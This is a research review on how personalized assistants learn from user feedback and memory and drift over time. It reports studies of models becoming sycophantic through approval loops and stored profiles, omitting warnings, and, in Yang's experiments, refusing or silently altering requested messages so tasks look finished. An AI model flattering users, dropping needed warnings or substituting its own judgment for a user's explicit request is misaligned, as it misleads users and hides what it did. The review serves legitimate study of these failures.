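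If all five readings are equally likely, a learner that guesses will be right 20% of the time. Asking "Was it too preachy?" raises that to 40%. One time in five he says yes, and otherwise the learner has to guess among the four remaining readings:

$$\frac15 + \frac45 \cdot \frac14 = \frac25$$

"What would you change first?" is a much better question because Colin's answer would differ depending on what he meant. If he finds it hard to explain, he could tap the sentence about the children, much as FeedbackGPT's users commented on a highlighted passage. The assistant would learn from his answer what was wrong with this draft, but it would still need to see how he reacts to other drafts before applying the rule to everyone he writes to.

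According to Sharma's participants, assistants rarely ask such questions. One complained that a coding assistant "just takes your command as law".

### Do complaints and praise make a model better?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search about 334,000 longer conversations and extracted about 174,000 examples of feedback, with about 15 complaints for every instance of praise. In the conversations that a person had also read, only 43% of the examples the model flagged were correct, and it found 58% of the real feedback.

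They then trained three small models on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had no training as chat assistants, so almost any chat data might have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 rated it better than the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised replies. With two other automatic judges, the advantage of praised replies over random chats was four and six points.

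Praise can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS data, many of these requests came from people encouraging a model to break its safety rules. A model trained to do more of whatever users praise would learn from that praise too.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had drawn a complaint, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and trained two small models on the results. The scores below are for one of those models, Vicuna-7B.

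| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, complex requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| LMSYS, replies from scratch | 6.5 | 28.7 |
| LMSYS, replies that used the complaint | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| WildChat, replies from scratch | 6.4 | 28.0 |
| WildChat, replies that used the complaint | 6.9 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints improved answers to short questions but worsened answers to complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow clear instructions less closely.

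In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the fault is in how researchers judge the results. They tested two models on 1,000 real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53% and 26%.

They then looked only at cases where the reply written using the complaint fixed the problem and the other reply didn't. A language model that compared the two replies without the complaint picked the corrected one 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This is a serious problem for personalization, because a judge that isn't given Colin's objection may well pick the version with the sermon.

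The exact fix rates for real chats are uncertain because the automatic check agreed only weakly with a human's verdicts. But complaints also helped when the researchers planted errors in good replies, where the check was much more reliable. Specific complaints helped most. In one test, Qwen fixed 49% of planted errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. By that measure, a specific complaint like "skip the sermon" should be far more useful to a learner than a thumbs-down.

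Before the test on real chats, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, which made up 52% of the feedback. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Like the quality filters Jin and colleagues used, this filter would probably discard most of what Colin is trying to teach.

### People who tried to correct a companion's values

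The most direct evidence about teaching values in daily use comes from AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, collected 77 social media posts about companions' discriminatory remarks, most of them sexist. They also interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such remarks, and watched them try again. These users wanted the companion to stop demeaning people, not just to change its style.

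| Strategy | Users (of 20) | What users said about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, regenerate or rewrite the remark | 11 | Often temporary, with similar remarks later |
| Give a low rating | 9 | One rating does little, but several may help |
| Reason with the companion | 11 | Can last a long time, but takes patience |
| Speak gently and set an example | 6 | One companion improved, but not for a new account |
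| Express anger | 7 | Sometimes worked, sometimes failed after hours of arguing |
| Rewrite the character's description | 8 | Fewer such remarks, though old conversations could bring them back |
| Step outside the role-play, or hint at a better reply | At least 4 | A quick apology, with the character's bias unchanged |

Users generally thought reasoning and gentle persuasion worked best in the long run. Their impressions were mostly of short-term effects, and the researchers did not measure whether the corrections lasted. The companions also ran on models from 2024 or earlier.

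One simple explanation that fits the reports is that corrections may be stored in the text of the conversation. Deleting a remark removes one bad example from that text, while an argument adds many sentences that the model can draw on in its next reply. This would explain why one user's companion made discriminatory remarks again when the user talked to it from a new account. If so, a lesson could also disappear when a conversation grows too long for the model to read in full.

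An apology is weak evidence that a companion has learned a value. A better test would be whether, after learning not to belittle women, it also stopped belittling poor people, assuming its user objected to both for the same reason. Trying to correct a companion was also hard on some users. One argued for hours without changing the companion's attitude and ended up exhausted. Others hesitated to delete a conversation because that would erase happy memories along with the insult.

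### Who speaks up, and when

Fan and colleagues recruited people who had complained in public and tried to fix the problem, so their interviews left out anyone who had quietly deleted the app. Feedback in chat logs has the same bias, because it comes from people who spoke up when they thought it was worthwhile.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to label 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Many of these users left. In other cases, the assistant answered a different question from the one the user meant, and nobody pointed it out. Even when the conversation had more than one user message, the user gave no open sign of half of the failures.

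The labels are estimates, since a user who leaves abruptly may have been satisfied. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. Because these conversations ended with the model's reply, users had no chance to object, so the result can't show whether people now speak up more.

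Skilled users are more likely to speak up. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a language model rate users' skill in about 21,000 conversations. Failures appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%. This means about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 3 for the least skilled, so a log of complaints greatly overrepresents the most skilled users relative to their use of the assistant. The comparison is partly circular, because refining requests and questioning answers counted towards the skill rating. Still, it suggests that a company that learns from complaints will hear least from its least skilled users, who need the most help.

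The same bias can mislead an assistant that learns only from Colin. Suppose he likes 80 of 100 replies but praises only two of them, and complains about ten of the 20 he dislikes. An assistant that counts his comments will find five complaints for every instance of praise and wrongly infer that he dislikes most replies. It could correct for this with data on how often he comments on replies he likes and on replies he dislikes, but the comments alone don't provide that.

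It also matters which replies he complains about. If all ten complaints are about drafts he has to send to someone, and he reads the ten preachy answers about his own health without complaining, the assistant may stop moralizing in his emails but continue when he asks about his health. Asking him about one reply in 20, chosen at random, would show what he thinks of the replies he doesn't normally complain about. This would interrupt him five times per 100 replies, and it would work only if he also answered when he had no strong feelings about the reply.

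## Tests of whether a personalized model drifts from what its user wants

An assistant that learns from Colin for months can give too much weight to what pleases him now, or too much to what he wanted in the past. Researchers have tested for both errors, mostly with stored profiles and scripted histories rather than months of real use.

### How approval produces more agreement

Colin gives a reply a thumbs-up partly because it was useful and partly because it told him what he hoped to hear. The click doesn't record how much each reason counted. Training the model to produce more replies like the ones he approved therefore also makes it more likely to agree with him, which gives him more agreement to approve in the next batch.

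Some invented numbers show how this builds up. Suppose Colin regularly asks whether something about his health needs attention, and the right answer is "no, you're fine" 20% of the time. In January the assistant reassures him exactly when it should. He gives a thumbs-up to 80% of reassuring replies and 60% of replies that raise a risk. After each round of ratings, the learner resets the share of reassuring replies, $p$, in proportion to the approval they earned:

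$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.6\,(1-p)}$$

| Round | Reassuring replies | Replies with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 25% | 65% |
| 2 | 31% | 66% |
| 3 | 37% | 67% |
| 4 | 44% | 69% |
| 5 | 51% | 70% |

By the fifth round, at least 31% of all replies reassure him when they shouldn't, yet his approval has risen by six points. Anyone judging the assistant by its ratings would think it was steadily improving. Training methods often penalize a model for moving far from its original version, which could slow this feedback loop or stop it partway.

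The loop depends on people rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by grading how agreeable replies were in three datasets where people had chosen the best of several. When two replies differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third.

Much of that preference was harmless, because the user was right and the reply should have agreed. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Chatbot Arena users, who vote on replies to their own questions, leaned towards the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Participants in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, leaned slightly towards the less agreeable one. Colin also rates replies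 to his own questions, so his situation is closer to Chatbot Arena.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether training amplifies a small bias. They had a language model write scoring rules for 20 admirable-sounding values. The rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a rule that promoted the value and one with a rule that promoted its opposite, and used a language model to apply the rules.

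| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement in the copies trained to promote the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.3 points |
| 250 | +1.1 points |
| 500 | +1.7 points |
| 1,000 | +3.0 points |

The gap grew, as expected from the feedback loop, but it was modest. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random gave gaps in both directions. The result shows that repeated updates can amplify a bias, but because no person rated anything during this training, it doesn't show how fast one user's clicks would amplify one.

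The best-known case from a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The following month, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company judged that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

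Those ratings came from many people and shaped one model for everyone, so the episode doesn't show an assistant drifting towards one person's wishes. A personalized model might drift towards flattery more easily, because it has no ratings from other users who dislike it. In PRISM-X, tuning on ratings made replies more sycophantic, but that was a single round of training. A direct test would retrain one person's model on that person's ratings several times and measure after each round how often it agreed when it shouldn't.

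### Memory can raise agreement without any ratings

An assistant can become more agreeable just from having information about its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" The requests were adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the writer was at fault.

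Each model answered under three conditions: with no background information, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile made from those conversations. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no background | With conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
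| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, the profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. Unrelated conversations written by a language model also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user.

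The students also rated explanations of ten political topics. Explanations written with a student's conversation history moved a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views correctly. So a model that infers its user's views more accurately can also echo them more closely.

This is strong evidence that real context can change a model's advice, but weaker evidence of how much it does so in daily use. The ten conflicts weren't the students' own, and the models date from 2025. The automatic judge agreed with the majority of human raters on about 82% of a sample.

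Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure and more models, and found a smaller effect. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that the model shouldn't simply accept. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on a match between the person and the claim.

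Two other tests give much higher failure rates, partly because of how researchers built them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of memories about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. For the median model, 97% of the test cases produced a reply that deferred to the user's beliefs or identity, and 53% of a separate set produced a reply that used a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life. But the researchers had used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The 97% therefore shows that almost every model has this weakness, but doesn't measure how often Colin would run into it.

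Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, compared six models with and without memory systems on 1,700 questions. Memory lowered their overall scores by 26% to 61%. About half of the questions test for repetitive answers, so the overall drop is a poor measure of values, but 100 questions present moral or social dilemmas in which the user's profile could lead the model to take the user's side. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting that influence fell from 83 out of 100 without memory to between 43 and 51 with the four memory systems.

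### A stored taste that removes a warning

Colin's general preference for short replies can also cause harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests what happens when an assistant has stored a preference for short answers and the user then asks a question whose answer includes a fact they need for a decision. With that preference stored, models left out critical information more often, usually with no sign to the user that anything was missing. This happened whether the user had stated the preference or the model had written the stored note itself.

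Across 100 scenarios, the effect ranged from 0.07 for the least affected model to 0.49 for Gemini on the benchmark's summary measure. Two models barely changed, regardless of how the preference had entered their memory, so storing a preference doesn't inevitably cause the effect.

In this kind of drift, the assistant does what Colin asked but neglects something he cares about more. His preference for brevity is easy to store and applies to every reply, while his wish to hear about risks matters only in some. The assistant can keep a reply short by leaving out a warning he would have wanted. Colin doesn't see that the warning is missing, so he has no reason to give the reply a thumbs-down.

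### When an old preference wins

Drift can also happen in the other direction, when the user changes. In July, after his heart scare, Colin would welcome some nagging, but the assistant still has months of conversation in which he asked it not to nag. If he now says outright that he has changed his mind, the assistant has to use the newer statement even though the older ones are still in its context.

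Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested this with dialogues in which a user's meal, music or learning preferences change. In one, a user who likes visual material switches to reading, and later mentions that "visual" was an earlier choice that no longer applies. Asked for the user's latest preference, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered "visual". The reminder had made the old preference more prominent. Reordering the same messages to put such a reminder closer to the question raised this model's rate of outdated answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either order.

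The small models hadn't lost the new preference. A simple classifier trained to read a model's internal state gave the current preference a probability of about 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama on average, even when the model had just answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trace the error to attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. They explain it with a simplified model that copies a preference with a probability equal to its attention weight. If the current preference has a score of $s_c$ and each of $k$ old ones has a score of $s_o$, then

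$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k\,e^{s_o}}$$

Suppose the current preference scores one point higher than each old one. The model picks the current preference 73% of the time when there is one old preference, 48% when there are three, and 25% when there are eight. Old preferences can together outweigh the current one even though each scores lower. This would be a problem for Colin if he changed his mind, because he has spent the spring asking in a dozen different ways not to be lectured.

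Stronger models handle simple changes much better. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly after 256 changes to the same item, while GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times. But newer models still fail when the history is more complicated. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, although both were always correct when given a summary of the final state. A current assistant will therefore probably keep up with a user who simply changes their mind, but it might misapply a standard if the user added each of its exceptions in a different month.

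### Changes that nobody announces

Colin may never announce his change of mind. He might mention a cardiologist, ask about low-salt recipes and stop asking about wine, leaving the assistant to infer the change. *MemDerive* (2026) compares how well memory systems handle stated and implied changes, using questions about records that change over time. The systems updated 82% of the affected answers after a stated change, but 41% after an implied one. They kept more than 90% of the answers that should have stayed the same, so the main problem was too little updating.

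A personalized model can store evidence of a user's new preference and still act on the old one. *TRACE* (2026) describes a user who used to prefer familiar places and predictable outings but later talks about exploring unfamiliar neighborhoods with no plan. When the user asks whether to book a rigid six-hour guided tour, the system retrieves both observations but still relies on the old preference, because it never inferred that the new behavior had replaced it.

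*STALE* (2026) reports a system that recognized, when asked directly, that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When the user then asked for local resources in Seattle, the system's search ranked an outdated Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth. The outdated memory seemed more relevant because the request mentioned Seattle.

Colin could cause the same error with a question like "Same approach as always: can I have a second glass?" Because the question refers to the old arrangement, a search for related memories will find his spring instructions before anything about the cardiologist. A direct test ("Do you know I had a heart scare?") would wrongly suggest that the assistant was up to date.

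### Holding people to their earlier decisions

An assistant can also detect a clear change in what its user wants and fail to adapt to it. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this lock-in, where the assistant's picture of who the user has been overrides what the user asks for now, without permission. This is the opposite error from sycophancy, which gives too much weight to the present.

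In one of Yang's experiments, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the discussion, such as an email offering Alex the job back. Each of the six models had 45 runs.

| Model | Wrote the requested message | Messages with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
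| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

The history caused the resistance, since the five models that also received the request as the first message of a new conversation wrote the message every time. With the history, Claude usually withheld the message and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. DeepSeek usually wrote it, but most of its changes added an apology, self-blame or a softer tone. In another scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision, and another 36 contained an email that instead paused or delayed the plan to go public.

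Yang recruited 360 participants for a role-play about a $10,000 investment to find out what people do with an altered message. Participants first worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting a startup. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Each participant received one of six replies, which Yang had written in advance and assigned at random.

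In one group of 60 people, the assistant supplied a letter that suspended the investment instead of canceling it, and 45 (75.0%) sent it. Of those 45, 11 still said their final intention was to cancel, and 34 reported a different intention. The letter may have changed those 34 people's minds, or they may have adjusted their account to fit what they had sent.

Open resistance, by contrast, made participants less likely to send the letter. In an analysis that also included 125 people whom Yang had excluded because of a technical problem, about 89% sent it when the assistant simply complied, compared with about 55% when the assistant objected, challenged the decision or asked for permission to give advice. People who meet open resistance know about it, so they can argue or write the letter themselves. When the assistant substitutes a different letter, the task looks finished, and a log of completed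 tasks would show it as a success.

Because the replies were scripted, this experiment measures how people respond to substitution. The model runs indicate that substitution can happen. Both concern a single decision within one story rather than a standard learned over months. Lock-in is also sometimes welcome. Yang describes a programmer who had told an assistant never to supply complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, it refused, and he was delighted. Colin might feel the same if he had said in July, "Don't let me talk you out of this."

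### How quickly should an assistant update?

A faster learner would fix many of these outdated answers, but it would also follow moods and accidents. Let $m$ be the assistant's estimate of how much nagging Colin wants, from 0 to 1, and let $x$ be his latest signal. A simple update rule is

$$m' = m + \eta\,(x - m)$$

where $\eta$ is the speed of learning. After $n$ consistent signals, the estimate has covered $1-(1-\eta)^n$ of the distance to the new value.

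| Speed ($\eta$) | Signals needed to cover 90% of a real change | How far one moody signal can move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

If Colin sends one clear signal a week, the slowest learner needs five months to adjust to the change in what he wants after his heart scare. The fastest needs a month, but one irritable evening moves it halfway to the opposite conclusion. No fixed learning speed handles both cases well, because a lasting change and a bad evening look the same at first.

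How quickly a personalized model should adapt depends on how often its user's wants really change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 long-running interests in data on what people engaged with online. People kept returning to 77% of these interests, while 13% faded. Sudden bursts were ambiguous because they could reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. The data cover only interests, and values may change even more slowly.

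Some signals look like a preference but shouldn't lead to a lasting update. In a study for *CAPTURE* (2026), participants labeled each preference extracted from their own chat sessions as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. Only the first kind clearly calls for a lasting change. Purchases can also be weak evidence of a user's own taste. In an example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user buys jasmine tea as a birthday gift for a sister. Similarly, if Colin asks for help with a strict diet for his brother, a model that updates too readily could infer that Colin wants to follow one.

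A fair test of whether an assistant adapts to a changed preference has to include later conversations where that preference matters. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulated conversations for this. The plan for each change sets how openly the user signals it, and the topic has to come up in at least three later sessions.

The test also has to catch a learner that changes too much, because checking only the tastes that have reversed would favor a learner that changed everything. *WASP* (2026), which adapts a model's weights as new feedback arrives, separates three cases: film genres where the user's taste has reversed, genres where new ratings confirm the old taste, and genres the user hasn't mentioned again.

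One way to handle real changes in what a user wants is to gather more information while they are happening. In *PEARL*'s (2026) simulations, 75% of users changed their preferences over the first three rounds and then settled. Every method did much worse during the change, but a method that kept trying uncertain options finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the option that looked best. The simulations left out users whose preferences never settle.

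### What the remedies achieve

**Expiring memories.** *TEPA* (2026) tested an assistant on users whose preferences reversed completely. The assistant succeeded 14% of the time when it kept every old memory and 84% of the time when it had no memory. Overwriting old entries with the newest ones helped, but the results were still worse than with no memory. The full method, which tried out each new preference before adopting it and withdrew the old one, removed the harm from outdated memories but performed only about as well as having no memory.

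Deleting memories by age would be less precise. Most PRISM-X participants still agreed with the wishes they had stated two years earlier, so an assistant that deleted everything after six months would lose a lot of good information. Evidence against a memory is a better reason to withdraw it, but the assistant has to recognize that evidence, and memory systems often missed it when a change was only implied.

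Labeling a memory as withdrawn may not be enough either. *HabitusMem* stored a label each time a user took back a preference, and recorded all ten cases correctly. The model that used those memories answered only one of the ten correctly, compared with none when the memories were plain text. Labels helped more with preferences that apply only in some situations, raising correct answers from seven out of ten to all ten.

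**Asking for confirmation.** Asking the user can distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change in preference with less effort than weeks of feedback. After Colin's first request for a stricter tone, the assistant could ask, "Is that for today, or from now on?" However, Liang and colleagues' PAHF experiments showed that an assistant that asks only when it has no relevant note will keep following an outdated one. It also has to ask when new evidence conflicts with a note.

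The timing of the question matters too. Yang's participants were less likely to finish a task when the assistant resisted or asked to advise them first, but the figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from asking permission. The model runs suggest that it is better to carry out the request first. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 requested messages, and when the executive then invited its opinion, it raised points from the earlier conversation every time. An assistant could similarly do what Colin asks and then mention that the request differs from what he said in May.

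**Memory the user can inspect.** Colin can find wrong or outdated notes by reading a memory page, but several of the failures described here would not show up there. In the *TRACE* example, the system had stored the right information and still used the old preference. In Bhattacharjee's experiment, the profile that increased inappropriate agreement was accurate. Colin could read "takes blood pressure medication, values his independence" and agree with all of it without knowing that the line makes the assistant less likely to contradict him.

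A log of how memories affected replies might reveal more. The assistant could show Colin its answer with and without his profile, the same comparison Jain and colleagues made. If only the version without the profile contained a warning, he would see that the profile had led the assistant to omit it. None of the experiments here measured whether users catch drift by reading the assistant's memory of them, so the benefit of inspection is plausible but untested.

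Fixed limits can restrict when memory influences a reply. Hu and colleagues tested filters that drop less relevant memories and methods that compress them. These helped only partly and often made useful personalization worse, and even the best systems still performed well below the same models without memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. They didn't test this rule, but they found that the profile's effect shrank when a long conversation separated it from the question, with a total increase of 2 to 4 points instead of 7.

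People sometimes need an assistant to use their personal information, so removing all of it would go too far. To detect this overcorrection, Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using its memories. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding sycophancy and irrelevant memories, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful ones. Across models, the two skills were only weakly related.

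Other limits protect particular content. Colin's assistant could follow a rule that no rating or stored preference may remove a warning about a drug interaction. That would stop the approval loop from gradually removing those warnings. It would also override his taste for short replies, so he would occasionally read a sentence he already knows. The rule wouldn't settle how firmly to advise him about wine, where the right answer depends on what he wants. He could set his own limit there, such as "never tell me to cut down", but after July the assistant would need to be able to ask whether he still meant it.

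## Studies over days and weeks: does the user change too

If Colin's assistant does exactly what he wants by December, it may have learned his standard, or he may have come to accept what it was already doing. Comparing its behavior with his preferences in December can't show which happened.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. On a scale from 0 (never mention a risk) to 10 (mention every risk), Colin wants a 7 in January and the assistant behaves like a 3. Each week the assistant moves 30% of the way towards him, and he moves 10% towards it. The gap shrinks by 40% a week, and after ten weeks they agree at about 6. If each moved 20% instead, the gap would close just as fast, but they would agree at about 5. Colin might be just as satisfied with a 5 as with a 6, even though he would have moved twice as far from what he originally wanted.

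### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem formally. Most alignment methods score a system's behavior with one fixed reward function. Their model has a different reward function for each "cognitive state", $\theta$, which covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action, $a$, affects the person's next state as well as the next situation, $s$:

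$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Colin may therefore score the same reply differently in January and October, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. A system trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly and being truly satisfied.

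In this example with invented scores, Colin starts in January by giving a warning +1 and a soothing reply that plays down the risk −1. A single soothing reply changes his outlook, and from then on he gives soothing replies +2 and warnings −1. The table shows the totals for ten conversations.

| Preferences used for scoring | Always warn | Always soothe |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | +10 | −10 |
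| His preferences at the time of each conversation | +10 | +17 |
| His final preferences | +10 | +20 |

Warnings score better by Colin's initial preferences, and soothing scores better by his final ones. Soothing also scores better when each conversation is scored by his preferences at the time, as long as there are more than three conversations, because the later scores outweigh the bad first one.

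Always using the initial preferences isn't safe, because the system would keep acting on what Colin wanted before his heart scare. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. One cautious rule allows only behavior that every version of the person rates at least as highly as having no assistant. If having no assistant scores 0, six warnings and four soothing replies would pass, because Colin rates them +2 both before and after the change. In another of their examples, where a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, only doing nothing passes.

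The paper's definition of influence is its most useful part for experiments. A system influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it, so measuring influence requires a comparison group.

### Five days of relationship advice

The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues compared three groups. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations (memory), another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire (survey), and the third's had no personal information.

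Most of the changes came with repeated use, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. The table gives effects in residual standard deviations, which measure the variation in scores that the statistical model doesn't explain.

| Outcome | Change per session without personalization | Difference with personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | +0.19 | None found |
| Finding it competent | +0.15 | None found |
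| Finding it useful | +0.12 | None found |
| Finding the conversation deep or intimate | +0.12 | None found |
| Pieces of personal information shared | +0.13 | A further +0.08 per session with memory |
| Willingness to act on its advice | +0.08 | −0.35 (memory) and −0.41 (survey) after the first session |

All three groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of repeated use from, say, getting used to the daily questions.

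People with a personalized chatbot were at first less willing to act on its advice than the control group, though willingness then rose faster in the survey group than in the control group. In the first session, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember but was already instructed to personalize, so the wording of those instructions may explain the lower initial willingness.

Personalization also affected where people were willing to seek advice. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice, but the survey group wasn't. On a seven-point scale, the survey group rated its comfort with asking experts 0.30 points higher than the control group did. The difference for friends was similar but not statistically significant.

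The memory group shared more personal details as the days went by, but did not describe its conversations as more intimate. This result needs to be replicated because it came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons. If it holds up, Colin might give an assistant with memory more to learn from without noticing.

### A month with a friendlier model

A longer trial had similar results for personalization. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. The warmer versions acted more like a friend, for instance by showing emotion and sharing things about themselves. In half the conditions,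 the model could see its earlier conversations with the participant.

Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had no measurable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It slightly shifted their view of the model from tool toward friend (+3.0 points out of 100) and made AI in general seem more conscious to them (+4.5). Making the model warm rather than cold had larger effects on both ratings (+14.5 and +11.0).

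The trial also gives a reason to distrust early ratings. In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. A system trained on these early ratings would therefore overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run.

Yet at the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm model scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. The effect did not appear in a separate group who had talked to the model only once, a month earlier. This is influence in Carroll's sense, because participants randomly assigned to different models ended up wanting different things. A personalized model that then adapted to that wish would be learning a preference it had helped to create.

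### People choose the AI that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects outside the conversation. The study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Some had 12 sessions discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had no assigned AI. The AI kept no memory between sessions.

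At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Their preference for seeking advice from close friends and family rather than the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to feeling almost as well understood by the AI as by other people.

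The effects were small, and the researchers had chosen dilemmas where uncritical support could do harm. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one did not make people less humble about their opinions or more likely to think themselves better than average.

In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each unlabeled version and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An assistant that learned from such choices would become more agreeable, as in the approval loop. The three-week trial suggests that this could change its users' expectations of other people.

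### Theory: how flattery can mislead a perfect reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation, with no human participants, to study whether a chatbot could lead even a perfect reasoner to a false belief (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*).

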